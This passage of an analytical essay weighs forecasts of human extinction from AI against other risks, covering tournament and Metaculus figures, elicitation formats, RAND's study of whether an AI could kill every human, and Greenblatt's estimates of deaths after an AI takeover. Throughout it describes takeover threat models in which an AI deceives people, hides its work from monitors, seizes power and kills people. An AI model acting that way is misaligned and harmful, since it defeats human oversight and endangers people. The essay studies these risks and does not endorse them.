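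It can't do so for nuclear war, where the same correction raises the Metaculus factor from 48 to between 160 and 220, three or four times the superforecasters' 54. Either the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was much more likely to lead to extinction than the Metaculus forecasters did, or they didn't take the threshold of 5,000 survivors literally. A commenter on Morris's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (2023), a post about plans for another tournament, guesses that many forecasters were imagining losses of 99 to 99.99 percent. Even a 99.99 percent loss would leave more than 160 times as many people alive as the question allowed. If the commenter is right, the tournament's factors are too small for every cause, and asking about several levels between 10 percent dead and 5,000 alive would reveal this.

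Differences in thresholds don't explain why the factor for AI was only 1 in 2008. A billion people was then about 15 percent of humanity. If disasters become rarer in proportion to the share of people they kill, as the historical record roughly suggests, a 10 percent threshold would have raised the catastrophe estimates by about half, making the factors about 1.5 for AI and 15 for nuclear war. The survey's extinction threshold was also stricter than the tournament's, which should have made its factors larger. The remaining explanations are the choice of participants and the wording, which counted only deaths from superintelligent AI.

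The superforecasters and AI experts in the tournament answered identical questions, so the difference between 5.6 and 4 must come from who answered. It may be chance, since only 29 AI experts answered the extinction question. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives confidence intervals for the median estimates of extinction from all causes: 0.55 to 1.23 percent for superforecasters and 3.41 to 10 percent for experts. If the catastrophe medians are held fixed, the all-cause factor could be between 7 and 16 for superforecasters and between 2 and 6 for experts.

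The AI experts' factor also depends on when the organisers measured it. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says that the AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 fell from 6 to 3 percent over the tournament. The superforecasters' median fell from 0.5 to 0.38 percent. If the AI experts had put catastrophe at 12 percent throughout, their factor would have risen from 2 to 4. Karger doesn't know whether persuasion or the news at the time caused the change.

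The choice of date makes a bigger difference than the choice of people. These factors come from the medians that Hadshar reports:

| Group and cause | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, AI | 100 | 24 | 5.6 |
| AI experts, AI | 18 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Superforecasters, nuclear weapons | 500 | 183 | 54 |
| Superforecasters, natural hazards | 6.5 | 11 | 12 |

Superforecasters seem to have expected both AI and nuclear arsenals to become more capable of killing everyone, while asteroids and volcanoes stay as they are. The 2030 column should be read with caution because its factor of 100 for AI is based on an extinction forecast of one in a million. The factors for AI by 2100 are larger among the participants who best predicted others' forecasts, at 21 for the top 20% of superforecasters and 12.5 for the top five AI experts.

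### Why AI's estimate falls less

The tournament didn't ask forecasters to explain the factor, but the arguments on the team pages suggest a reason. A nuclear war stops once the missiles have been launched or governments no longer give orders. The survivors then face hunger and cold, but nothing is trying to find and kill them. Some participants pictured AI as an agent, a system that pursues goals and can keep acting after its first attack. It might attack people to stop them from shutting it down, or improve itself until it had methods it lacked at the start.

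Hadshar also records the argument that an AI might need to succeed only once. That possibility raises the chance of a catastrophe as much as the chance of extinction, so it reduces the factor only if the first success leaves the survivors unable to resist the next attack.

AI would need to be only modestly deadlier than nuclear war at each stage to produce the difference in the table. Going from 10 percent dead to 5,000 survivors takes between 20 and 21 halvings of the population. If the chance of each halving leading to another were constant, the superforecasters' medians would imply a chance of about 92 percent for AI and 82 percent for nuclear war. Over 20 halvings, that gap compounds to a tenfold difference.

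The medians are also equally consistent with a system killing until nobody is left in 18 of every 100 AI catastrophes and stopping early in the other 82. The sceptics who doubted that an AI would bother to kill people in remote villages were in effect arguing about how often a system would have a reason to continue.

Persistence can't be the only thing that makes a factor small. Natural hazards have a factor of 12 in the tournament, well below nuclear war's 54, even though an asteroid doesn't pursue people. But a large enough asteroid could darken the sky over the whole planet, while the size of the arsenals limits nuclear war. The wording of the questions also matters. The tournament's questions were simply about deaths caused by AI, while those in the 2008 survey and the Metaculus series were narrower, and the tournament's factors for AI are mostly larger.

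### What medians and means hide

All these factors divide one group figure by another. Whether the figures are medians or means can matter a great deal, as three invented forecasters show:

| | Catastrophe | Extinction | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1% | 0.01% | 100 |
| Ben | 2% | 0.4% | 5 |
| Carla | 30% | 25% | 1.2 |
| Median | 2% | 0.4% | 5 |
| Mean | 11% | 8.47% | 1.3 |

The medians are Ben's answers, so Ana could lower her extinction estimate to one in a billion without changing the group's factor of 5. The means mostly reflect Carla's answers, because she contributes 30 of the 33 percentage points in the sum used to calculate the mean for catastrophe.

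Carla's large influence on the means can be justified. If a government trusted all three people equally and a catastrophe then happened, that would be evidence that Carla had been right, because she had given it 30 times the probability that Ana had. The government should then put 30/33 of its trust in her, and its estimate of the chance that the catastrophe would cause extinction would be 8.47 ÷ 11, or 77 percent. The ratio of medians implies only 20 percent. But the 77 percent depends heavily on Carla's judgement, and in a real survey she might have entered 30 without much thought.

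The geometric mean, which multiplies the three answers and takes the cube root, is a compromise. It gives 3.9 percent for catastrophe and 0.46 percent for extinction, a factor of 8.4. This factor always equals the geometric mean of the individual factors. However, if anyone answers zero, as a few of the superforecasters did, the geometric mean is zero whatever the others answered.

Estimates from real groups are as lopsided as those from the invented one. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* (CAIS is the Center for AI Safety) reports that when American adults gave a percentage chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100, the mean was 26 percent and the median 15 percent. Among the tournament's superforecasters, the highest estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. The individual answers are public, so researchers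 could calculate each participant's factor and report how those factors vary, which would be more informative than any ratio of group figures.

### Can people put numbers on very small chances?

The tournament's organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100 were 5 percent from all causes and 2 percent from AI. Both figures fall between the superforecasters' and the experts'. Karger admits wondering whether the tournament had taught the organisers anything they couldn't have learned by asking random people on the internet.

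The organisers then gave the same people a different form. It listed ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). Respondents had to fill in the X in "1 in X" for each risk.

| Extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X" | Reduction |
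|---|---|---|---|
| All causes | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

The estimates fell by almost six orders of magnitude, though the respondents had received no new information about AI. That drop is far larger than any ratio between the catastrophe and extinction estimates in the tournament. But AI's estimate was 40 percent of the total on the first form and 50 percent on the second, so its share changed little. Comparisons between risks may therefore depend less on the form than the absolute numbers do. The respondents' estimates for catastrophe also dropped sharply.

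The experiment changed the format and the examples together, so it can't show which mattered. In a follow-up, the organisers removed the least likely examples, and several respondents chose the lowest probability still on the list. They may have had no real number in mind and only meant "very unlikely". A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement proposed a way to separate the two effects. One group would see the same rare events as percentages, such as 0.0003 percent for lightning. Another would use the "1 in X" format but see only fairly common events, such as the 1 in 100 lifetime risk of dying in a car accident.

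Percentages and "1 in X" odds can both mislead people. Everyday percentages mostly run from about 5 to 95, so someone who thinks an event is barely possible may write 1 or 2 because those feel like the smallest sensible answers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that some readers take a larger X to mean a larger risk, so 1 in 700 seems more likely to them than 1 in 500. It recommends giving the same risk in more than one format.

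People also seem to attach very different numbers to the same words. Karger recalls that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself on a podcast as an optimist about extinction from AI and then put the chance at about 15 percent. *US public perception of CAIS statement and the risk of extinction* mentions an earlier survey that offered words instead of percentages, in which 66 percent of Americans chose "not at all likely" for the next ten years. The ten-year limit explains part of the contrast with the later 15 percent median, but 46 percent still chose that answer for the next fifty years.

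A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity, expected the odds format to have a smaller effect on the tournament's participants, because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are more used to probabilities. The reader who had raised the issue accepted this but pointed out that an effect much smaller than six orders of magnitude could still be large. If the format lowered the superforecasters' 0.38 percent estimate for extinction from AI by a factor of only a thousand, it would become about 1 in 260,000. By September 2024, the organisers hadn't tried the format on superforecasters or experts.

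The lower number also doesn't deserve more trust just because it came with examples. Morris notes the long-known problem that people usually treat tiny probabilities as zero but tend to overestimate the chance of an unlikely event when someone asks them to think about it. The example of lightning can also push an estimate up. Karger asked Rodriguez for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and Rodriguez guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, Rodriguez changed the answer to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the 1 in 50,000 that Karger gave as correct.

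Researchers can use questions like that one to test which formats work, because the answers are known. Pavel Atanasov was leading such an experiment in 2024. In forecasts from a few hundred people, some formats had produced more accurate answers than others, though Karger wasn't sure the result would hold. In 2022, Karger and colleagues had proposed that forecasters also practise on simulated worlds, where an organiser can check their judgements of events less than 1 percent likely.

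No one will ever get that kind of feedback from extinction itself. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods* quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan's remark that apocalyptic predictions can't be verified by experiment, "at least not more than once".

A very small estimate also needs a very reliable argument behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the calculation and the theory behind it are sound. The full probability has two parts:

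P(event) = P(event | argument sound) × P(argument sound) + P(event | argument flawed) × P(argument flawed)

Suppose someone argues that AI has a 1 in 30 million chance of causing extinction. If the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and extinction would have a 1 percent chance in that case, the possibility of a flaw alone contributes 1 in 100,000, which is 300 times the original estimate. Hardly anyone could claim 99.9 percent confidence in an argument about AI in 2100, so 1 in 30 million is very hard to defend as a considered forecast. This calculation doesn't support an estimate of 2 percent either, because the result depends on what the forecaster believes would happen if the argument failed.

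### The temptation to answer zero

Forecasters might also give low estimates on purpose, since nobody can collect a reward after extinction. A Metaculus user once suggested, half-jokingly, that the best strategy on the extinction question is to enter the lowest possible probability.

The arithmetic is correct, but the gain is tiny. Under the Brier score, a common rule that penalises the square of the error, a forecaster who believes extinction has a 5 percent chance and says so loses 0.0025 points on a scale from 0 to 1 if humanity survives, while one who enters zero loses nothing. Another reader replied that Metaculus had a 6 percent chance of existing in 2100, and that the forecaster had a 1 percent chance of being alive and a 15 percent chance of still caring about the points. Together these make the odds of benefiting roughly 1 in 10,000. A forecaster who cares even slightly about accuracy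 should ignore such a reward.

The reply is less convincing for questions that close within a few years, because forecasters can expect to see their scores. Another problem is that a score too small to tempt people into lying is also too small to make them careful.

Reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts, avoids the problem. But if everyone expected everyone else to write 1 percent without thinking, writing 1 percent would score best. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that collusion and low-effort guessing could become stable strategies, and argue that organisers must design the rules to discourage both.

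Any temptation to answer zero would lower estimates of extinction much more than estimates of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, because most people would survive the catastrophe and could still collect a reward for a correct forecast. This would make the factors in the first table too large. But the same temptation would apply to nuclear war and pandemics, so it can't explain why AI's factor is the smallest.

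### Working up from smaller disasters

People judge tiny probabilities badly, so analysts have tried to calculate the chance of extinction from forecasts of smaller death tolls. The simplest way is to assume that the trend continues. Going from 10 to 95 percent dead halves the surviving population about four times. On Metaculus in September 2023, the estimate fell by a factor of 1.8 for AI and 48 for nuclear war between those two thresholds. If the AI estimate kept falling at the same rate for the remaining sixteen halvings, AI would have a 0.33 percent chance of leaving fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100, close to the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 percent.

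The match is probably a coincidence. The same rule gives nuclear war a chance of about 1 in 6 billion, while the superforecasters gave it 0.074 percent, more than four million times as much. Ord and colleagues' reasoning implies that nobody should believe the 1 in 6 billion figure, because the rule is far more likely than that to be wrong.

A more detailed calculation sorts outcomes into three bands by the share of people killed, with boundaries at 10 and 95 percent. It multiplies the chance of each band by a guess at how likely the survivors would be to die out, based on the damage to infrastructure and the climate. Metaculus forecasts gave AI and nuclear war each a 9.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. From these, the method produced a 2.8 percent chance of extinction from AI and 0.3 percent from nuclear war, which are lower than the catastrophe forecasts by factors of 3.4 and 32.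 But the method spreads outcomes evenly within each band, so it treats the 90 percent of futures without a nuclear catastrophe as if nearly all of them included a smaller nuclear war. More than a sixth of its nuclear extinction risk comes from those futures.

For AI, the uncertain part is whether a catastrophe that killed at least 95 percent of people would lead to extinction. The forecasts behind the calculation gave AI a 7.2 percent chance of killing that many, and the method assumed that the survivors would then die out in about 39 percent of cases, which puts the chance of extinction at about 2.8 percent. Another forecaster started from almost the same Metaculus figures and guessed 6 percent, more than twice as high.

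Guesses based on ruined infrastructure and a damaged climate don't account for an AI that keeps hunting the survivors. If such an AI always either stopped early or killed everyone, no AI disaster would end with 96 or 99 percent dead, and the entire 7.2 percent would be extinction. An AI capable of killing everyone might avoid smaller attacks that would alert people. A long period without AI disasters would then be weak evidence that extinction is unlikely, whereas a long period without large wars would at least suggest that wars large enough to kill everyone are rare.

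## How hard did RAND find it for AI to kill every human?

Forecasters can estimate the probability of extinction without explaining how an AI would kill the last survivors. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tried to work out how it might happen. All three are researchers at RAND, which also produced the risk assessment by Willis and colleagues. Vermeer, a physical scientist, described the project for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025).

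The team tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They expected the hypothesis to hold because humans are so adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. One convincing scenario would refute it, but a scenario that might kill everyone would not be enough if the team couldn't determine whether it would. The hypothesis could therefore survive even if the team found a possible extinction threat, so its survival would be little evidence of safety.

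The researchers asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try. This conceded a point to people worried about extinction and avoided a long argument about what AI systems will want. The researchers also counted only complete extinction, so an AI that destroyed civilisation but left a few scattered villages would not have met their standard.

### Nuclear weapons, pathogens and a heated planet

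The team examined three dangers that people often call existential. Vermeer thinks some people would probably survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads. The explosions couldn't reach everyone, the fallout couldn't cover all farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs. ÓhÉigeartaigh's *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a peer-reviewed survey of the research, reports that researchers disagree about whether an asteroid of that size would kill everyone.

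Pathogens were harder to judge. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. An engineered pandemic could probably kill an even larger share. But some communities would isolate themselves as soon as they understood the danger, and the AI would have to get the disease to them or kill them in some other way.

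The last case was geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale interference with the climate. If an AI only sped up ordinary climate change, people could move towards the poles. An industrial effort to heat the planet much further could leave them nowhere to go, but the AI would have to organise the work and hide it from international monitors.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the report's own verdicts, which don't quite match those in the essay:

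| Case | RAND report | Vermeer's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | No plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints and cause extinction | Would probably not kill everyone |
| Pathogens | Undetermined, but "we cannot rule out the possibility" | A plausible extinction threat |
| Geoengineering | A true extinction threat, though AI's role in it is unclear | Could make the whole planet uninhabitable if AI evaded monitoring |

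The essay is more sceptical in tone than the report. Vermeer writes that pandemics and nuclear war are more tangible concerns than "AI doom", concludes that killing everyone would be very hard for an AI, and advises against halting AI development. In the report, the team calls geoengineering "a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but Vermeer doesn't say in the essay whether the hypothesis survived. On pathogens, however, the essay is less sceptical than the report, in which the team couldn't decide whether the threat was likely.

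The RAND team thought that deliberately heating the planet could kill everyone, but could not say what AI would contribute to the effort. Humans might be able to do it without AI, so the geoengineering finding doesn't clearly refute the hypothesis about AI either.

### Four capabilities

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to wipe out humanity:

1. the objective of causing extinction;
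2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories;
3. the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
4. the ability to keep operating without human maintainers.

Vermeer writes that an AI lacking any of them would fail in the attempt. The need to operate without human maintainers is the most relevant to whether mass death becomes extinction. AI systems depend on power stations and data centres that people maintain, and The Sociable quotes the team's judgement that this infrastructure "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died. An AI could therefore disable itself by killing billions of people, before it reached the rest. Forecasters who expect an AI to keep hunting survivors assume that it has already solved this problem, presumably with capable robots.

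How much protection the four requirements offer depends on whether an AI that met some of them would be likely to meet the rest. If each had a 50 percent chance of being met, an AI would meet all four about 6 percent of the time if they were independent, and 50 percent of the time if they always came together. The truth is probably somewhere between, since an AI that could deceive people for years could probably also persuade them to give it control of factories and robots. RAND's researchers put no probability on any of the four. Vermeer considers it plausible that someone could build an AI that meets them all, perhaps unintentionally. Nobody seems to have done so yet. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control.

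The most disputed requirement is the objective of causing extinction. RAND's team found extinction implausible in all three cases unless someone deliberately sought it. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that catastrophic AI risk does not require an explicit intention to harm people. But the outcomes they count include irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment, so an AI could cause one of them without coming close to killing everyone.

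ÓhÉigeartaigh and some of the tournament's participants give a more direct counterexample, in which an AI alters the Earth's environment for its own purposes and humans die out as a side effect. This closely resembles RAND's geoengineering case, except that the AI doesn't intend to kill anyone. The RAND team answers that nobody could heat the planet that far by accident, because they would have to hide the project for years from people who would otherwise stop it. That is persuasive as long as people are still able to stop it. An AI that had already taken control would not need to hide the project, so it could cause extinction without intending to.

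A human group could also supply the objective and use AI as a tool. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Determining the True Extent of Terrorism’s Existential Threat* describes a terrorist attack meant to end humanity as plausible but requiring extraordinary scientific knowledge and resources. Few groups would want to end humanity. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that carried out nerve agent attacks, hoped to kill everyone except its several thousand members. If it had succeeded, a forecast question with a threshold of 5,000 survivors might not have counted the result as extinction.

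### What RAND did not estimate

The study doesn't estimate how likely AI is to cause extinction or a catastrophe that leaves survivors. Vermeer mentions extinction forecasts of 0 to 10 percent by 2100 and says the team doubted that such numbers help policymakers. The study therefore can't be used to calculate the probability that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, though it gives reasons to think this probability is low for some kinds of disaster.

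Those disasters could still be enormous. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one modelling team's estimates that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, mostly through crop failure and famine, and one between Russia and the United States more than 5 billion. Another team expects less soot and milder effects. Five billion deaths would be about 60 percent of humanity, six times the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, but a nuclear war that deadly would still not count as an extinction threat.

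The Existential Risk Observatory makes a similar complaint. It points out that RAND's team took seriously two of the three ways AI might cause nuclear war: deceiving people with authority over the weapons, and gaining unauthorised control of the systems. The team didn't count either as an extinction threat because it thought people would survive a nuclear winter.

The RAND team recognised that mass death could lead to extinction. An attacker might combine several methods, so that no single one had to kill nearly everyone. Survivors would also be more vulnerable to later threats, and The Sociable quotes the report's warning of "a high risk of extinction even with a viable surviving human population". ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees that one disaster would weaken humanity's defences against another, but calls extinction "a very high bar", even for several threats combined.

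RAND has since published work on less extreme outcomes. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) describes a RAND report with nine strategies against biological attacks that use AI, a risk it presents as potentially catastrophic yet manageable. Moon also contributed to *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026), which derives three indicators of AI risk from mathematical models of populations and ecosystems instead of using scenarios.

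### Would an AI need to kill everyone at once?

In a longer objection to the study, published in June 2025, the Observatory argued that an advanced AI need not use any of RAND's three methods, that conquerors seldom have to kill everyone, and that an AI in control could cause extinction at any pace it chose. On this view, RAND's team had measured the difficulty of something an AI would not need to do.

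The complaint about methods is logically correct, because the hypothesis covered every possible scenario and a study of three cannot establish it. The Observatory thought the researchers were trying to guess the plans of something vastly smarter than themselves. Lawfare quotes Yudkowsky and Soares, two prominent advocates of the view that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, who compare humanity in a conflict with such an AI to "a cavalry regiment from 1825" facing a modern army. The regiment's officers would not have anticipated weapons such as aircraft.

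RAND's implicit reply is that people are hard to reach whatever the weapon. An unknown weapon would still have to reach people in fishing villages and research stations. This reply applies to anything that kills one community at a time, but not to a change that affects the whole planet, such as RAND's own geoengineering case. Nobody can assess a method that nobody can describe, so the Observatory's point is a reason to be less confident in RAND's conclusion, but it doesn't show how much less. One reader complained that the Observatory should have offered a concrete example.

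The Observatory cites the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 as an example of how few people a conqueror may need to kill. The bombing killed 1,150 people, about 0.01 percent of the Netherlands' population of 9 million, and the country then surrendered. Counting the soldiers who died in the four days of fighting before the bombing would raise the share, but it would still be far below 1 percent.

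RAND's team could accept all this, because surrender isn't extinction and they had chosen to study only extinction. The example also depends on the Dutch having believed that most of them would live if they surrendered. People who knew that an AI meant to kill them all would gain nothing by surrendering, so the AI would have to hide its plans to get them to surrender. RAND's list already included the ability to deceive people.

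The argument about pace connects conquest to extinction, and it is the strongest objection to RAND's conclusion. Isolated communities are an obstacle to an AI that has to kill everyone quickly, before its power supply fails or its enemies regroup, but they matter much less if it has centuries. An AI in control could also make people maintain its machines until robots were ready to replace them, so it wouldn't need to run without humans right away.

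Events in the Netherlands after the surrender partly support the Observatory's view. Over the following years the occupiers murdered more than 100,000 of the country's roughly 140,000 Jews, about ninety times as many people as the bombing had killed. Control of the country made mass murder far easier, because they could use the Dutch civil service and railways. But more than a quarter of those they targeted survived, thousands of them in hiding, and outside armies ended the occupation after five years. Nobody outside could end a worldwide AI takeover, so the Observatory's claim that such a takeover would probably last is reasonable, though far from certain.

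RAND could answer that an AI must first take over, which would also require persuasion, deception and control of physical systems. On this view, a slow extinction needs most of the same capabilities, but in a different order and with far more time to acquire the last of them. RAND deliberately did not address whether an AI that ruled the world would use that time to kill everyone or would let most people live.

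The dispute suggests splitting the conditional extinction probability according to who is in charge after the catastrophe:

P(extinction | catastrophe) = P(extinction | catastrophe, humans in charge) × P(humans in charge | catastrophe) + P(extinction | catastrophe, AI in charge) × P(AI in charge | catastrophe)

The obstacles RAND found apply mainly to catastrophes in which humans are still in charge. Suppose they reduce the chance of extinction in those cases to 1 percent. The tournament superforecasters' forecasts implied that about 18 percent of all AI catastrophes would end in extinction. If 60 percent of the catastrophes that left an AI in charge ended in extinction, an AI would have to be in charge after about 29 percent of all AI catastrophes to reach that 18 percent. If 90 percent ended that way, an AI would have to be in charge after about 19 percent. A forecaster can therefore accept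 nearly everything RAND found and still think that almost a fifth of AI catastrophes would kill everyone.

### How the 2025 review compares

ÓhÉigeartaigh reaches similar conclusions to RAND on most causes. Nuclear war appears unlikely to cause extinction directly, and ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work describing a plausible way for a natural pandemic to cause extinction. Opinions about engineered pathogens vary widely. One pair of researchers calls the likelihood of extinction "extremely low" without ruling it out, while Ord's estimate for the coming century is as high as 1 in 30. On climate change, some authors think the direct risk of extinction is very low, and others think researchers have neglected the worst cases.

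History mostly supports the view that killing everyone is hard. Epidemics that European colonists brought to the Americas killed an estimated 90 percent of the indigenous population, but some people survived. Disease contributed to only 3.7 percent of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008. Scientists once thought that the Toba eruption nearly wiped out humans, but more recent evidence suggests that this is unlikely. None of these disasters involved an opponent that could plan, so they are better evidence about RAND's pathogen case than about an AI that had taken over.

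The review's view of AI is closer to the Observatory's. ÓhÉigeartaigh says AI could aid war and dangerous science, much as RAND's team did, but says the path most directly linked to extinction is losing control of an AI with superhuman abilities to think and plan. RAND's team took its three cases from older fears about nuclear weapons, disease and climate, and did not examine an AI takeover separately.

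The review offers no new probability. ÓhÉigeartaigh explains that the relevant events are extremely rare, unprecedented or the result of several interacting dangers, and that experts' estimates involve some guesswork. The review repeats Ord's estimate of 1 in 10 for AI as the likelihood of extinction, but Ord was estimating the broader risk of existential catastrophe.

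## If AI took over, would it kill everyone, most people or few?

RAND's researchers studied whether an AI could kill everyone, but not what it would do with people once it was in charge. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates how many people would die if misaligned AI systems, ones that badly defy their developers' intentions, seized effectively all power. He guesses that there would be a 25 percent chance of every human dying. He also expects about 50 percent of people to die on average, weighting each way a takeover might go by its likelihood.

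Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, and he thinks moderate disagreements about the answer should change few decisions. But he breaks the total down by cause, so a reader who disagrees with one number can replace it and see how the rest changes.

### What counts as death and extinction

Greenblatt uses an unusual definition of death. He counts people as dead if an AI turns them into extremely different people without their informed consent, for example by rewiring everyone's brain to approve of the AI. He also counts uploading (making a digital copy of someone's brain) as death if the person would object to it on reflection, but not if they agree to it.

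Extinction means that the takeover causes every human to die, in this sense, within 300 years. By this definition, humanity could be extinct even if billions of altered people were still walking around, and it could survive without any living bodies if everyone had agreed to be uploaded.

The 300-year window probably matters more. In the earlier example, AI takes over in 2090 and the last human dies in 2150. Greenblatt would count this as extinction, but the tournament would not, because its question covers only extinction by 2100. His window is also long enough to include the slow extinction that the Existential Risk Observatory accused RAND of ignoring.

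### How the 25 percent adds up

| Cause of death | Chance of extinction | How many people die |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion after the takeover | 15% | 25% chance that a high fraction die |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people on average |
| An active wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |

The largest cause is industrial expansion, a version of what some tournament participants described, in which AI kills people as a side effect. AI systems that had taken over might build factories and power plants so fast that they wrecked the climate or used up the living world for energy and materials.

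An AI might kill large numbers of people during a takeover to make victory more likely or to stop the survivors from fighting back later. Failed attempts could also kill many. An AI might also actively want to kill people, because they feature heavily in the material AI systems learn from and a system could end up with odd preferences about them. Greenblatt thinks this is unlikely, partly because an AI that reflected on its aims would probably settle on ones less specific than the state of the humans now alive.

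The three chances of extinction add up to 24 percent, which Greenblatt rounds to about 25. The sum is slightly too high because his 5 percent applies only if industrial expansion hasn't already killed everyone. If the causes are independent, the total is 1 − 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.96, or 22.5 percent, a small difference for guesses this rough. In the other 75 percent of takeovers, he expects about 35 percent of people to die on average. The expected share of humanity killed is therefore:

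0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35% ≈ 51%

About half of the expected deaths are in futures where some people survive.

Several readers who commented on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* thought the takeover itself would be deadlier than Greenblatt expected. He had been moderately persuaded by the record of human coups, which typically kill a small fraction of a country's people. The readers replied that coup leaders hold back because they want people to rule and countries to trade with, and an AI might need neither. Greenblatt answered that killing many people early could provoke a stronger response, and that an AI that gained control slowly might have nothing to gain from killing them by the end. He also questioned whether killing 90 percent of people would improve an AI's chances much more than killing 30 percent.

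One of these disagreements depends on how many people a nuclear war would kill. A reader suggested that an AI might start one to weaken humanity. Greenblatt guessed that a large nuclear war would kill less than a quarter of people, well below the 60 percent mentioned earlier. If the higher figure is right, such a takeover would be much deadlier than he assumed, but would still leave billions alive.

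Greenblatt's 25 percent is the chance of extinction after any takeover, including one that kills hardly anyone. The formula that splits AI catastrophes according to who is in charge afterwards uses the chance of extinction after a takeover that kills more than a tenth of humanity, so his figure can't be used in it directly. But his averages do give a maximum for that chance. If an average of 35 percent of people die in takeovers with survivors, at least 28 percent of those takeovers must kill more than a tenth of humanity. Then at least 46 percent of all takeovers are catastrophes, including those that cause extinction and ignoring the usual five-year limit, and at most 55 percent of those catastrophes can end in extinction.

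In the formula, the chance of extinction if AI takes over is therefore between 25 and 55 percent. If the chance is 1 percent when humans stay in charge, as in the earlier example, an AI would have to be in charge after between 32 and 71 percent of AI catastrophes to produce the superforecasters' 18 percent.

### Why sparing people would be cheap

Greenblatt agrees with the most worried writers that an AI with all the power and no reason to keep people alive would end up killing them. But he thinks survival is likely because even a very small reason to keep people alive might be enough.

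An AI that wanted to spread through space and use as much of the universe as it could would lose some of it with every delay, because distant galaxies are moving out of reach. To spare humanity, it would have to move people into shelters before its factories made the Earth uninhabitable, or do more of its building in space. Greenblatt thinks shelters would probably delay it by less than a month and very likely by less than a year. The AI would then lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. It would lose more by leaving the Earth intact, but probably still less than a billionth, and it might lose a trillionth by keeping people only as uploads.

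Paul Christiano, who made a similar argument earlier, pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that on animals they will never meet and on religions that most people don't follow. An AI that cared enough about humans to spend even a trillionth of its resources on them would leave them alive, if nothing else prevented it.

The AI might care a little about humans because of how people trained it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares this to how humans would probably treat a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Few people would let the octopuses die out if saving them took very few resources and was completely safe. An AI that had learned from human writing might take the same attitude to humans, which would leave them permanently disempowered but not extinct.

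Greenblatt's other reason is that someone else might reward the AI for sparing people. It might one day meet aliens who cared about humans. It might also take part in *acausal trade*, a proposed form of cooperation in which parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do. If the AI predicted that beings elsewhere wanted humans to survive and would do something it valued in return, it might spare people.

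Greenblatt gives an 85 percent chance that an AI would have at least a small motive to spare people. He first gives a 20 percent chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough, then lowers this to 15 percent because the motive might be large. Multiplying the 85 percent chance of a motive by the 85 percent chance that it is enough gives a 72 percent chance that people survive the industrial expansion, and a 28 percent chance that they don't. He lowers the 28 percent to about 25 because some AI systems might not want to expand quickly.

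In the later discussion he was more specific and slightly more pessimistic. He gave a 35 percent chance that an AI would care enough about humans for their own sake, and a 75 percent chance that trade with other beings, none of which anyone has observed, would supply the motive. The second figure assumed that the AI cared about such trade and that nobody offered more for a different outcome. If those conditions held and the two motives were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 84 percent, close to his original figure. Without trade it would be 35 percent, and by his reasoning everyone would die in most of the remaining 65 percent of cases, so his low estimate of extinction depends heavily on trade.

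He also raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people, from 25 to 35 percent, and put the chance of something effectively like extinction at about 25 percent. If the extinction figure covers industrial expansion alone, as the wording suggests, his total for extinction from all three causes would rise to about a third.

### When a small motive isn't enough

An impatient AI, one that cared far more about this month than next, might not accept even a short delay to spare humans. Greenblatt adds that such an AI would be less likely to take over, because it would value the distant rewards less and might accept a deal with humans instead.

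Competition could have the same effect. An AI that ruled alone would lose almost nothing by waiting a month, but if several AI systems were racing each other, one that stopped to build shelters might lose most of what it could have had. Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

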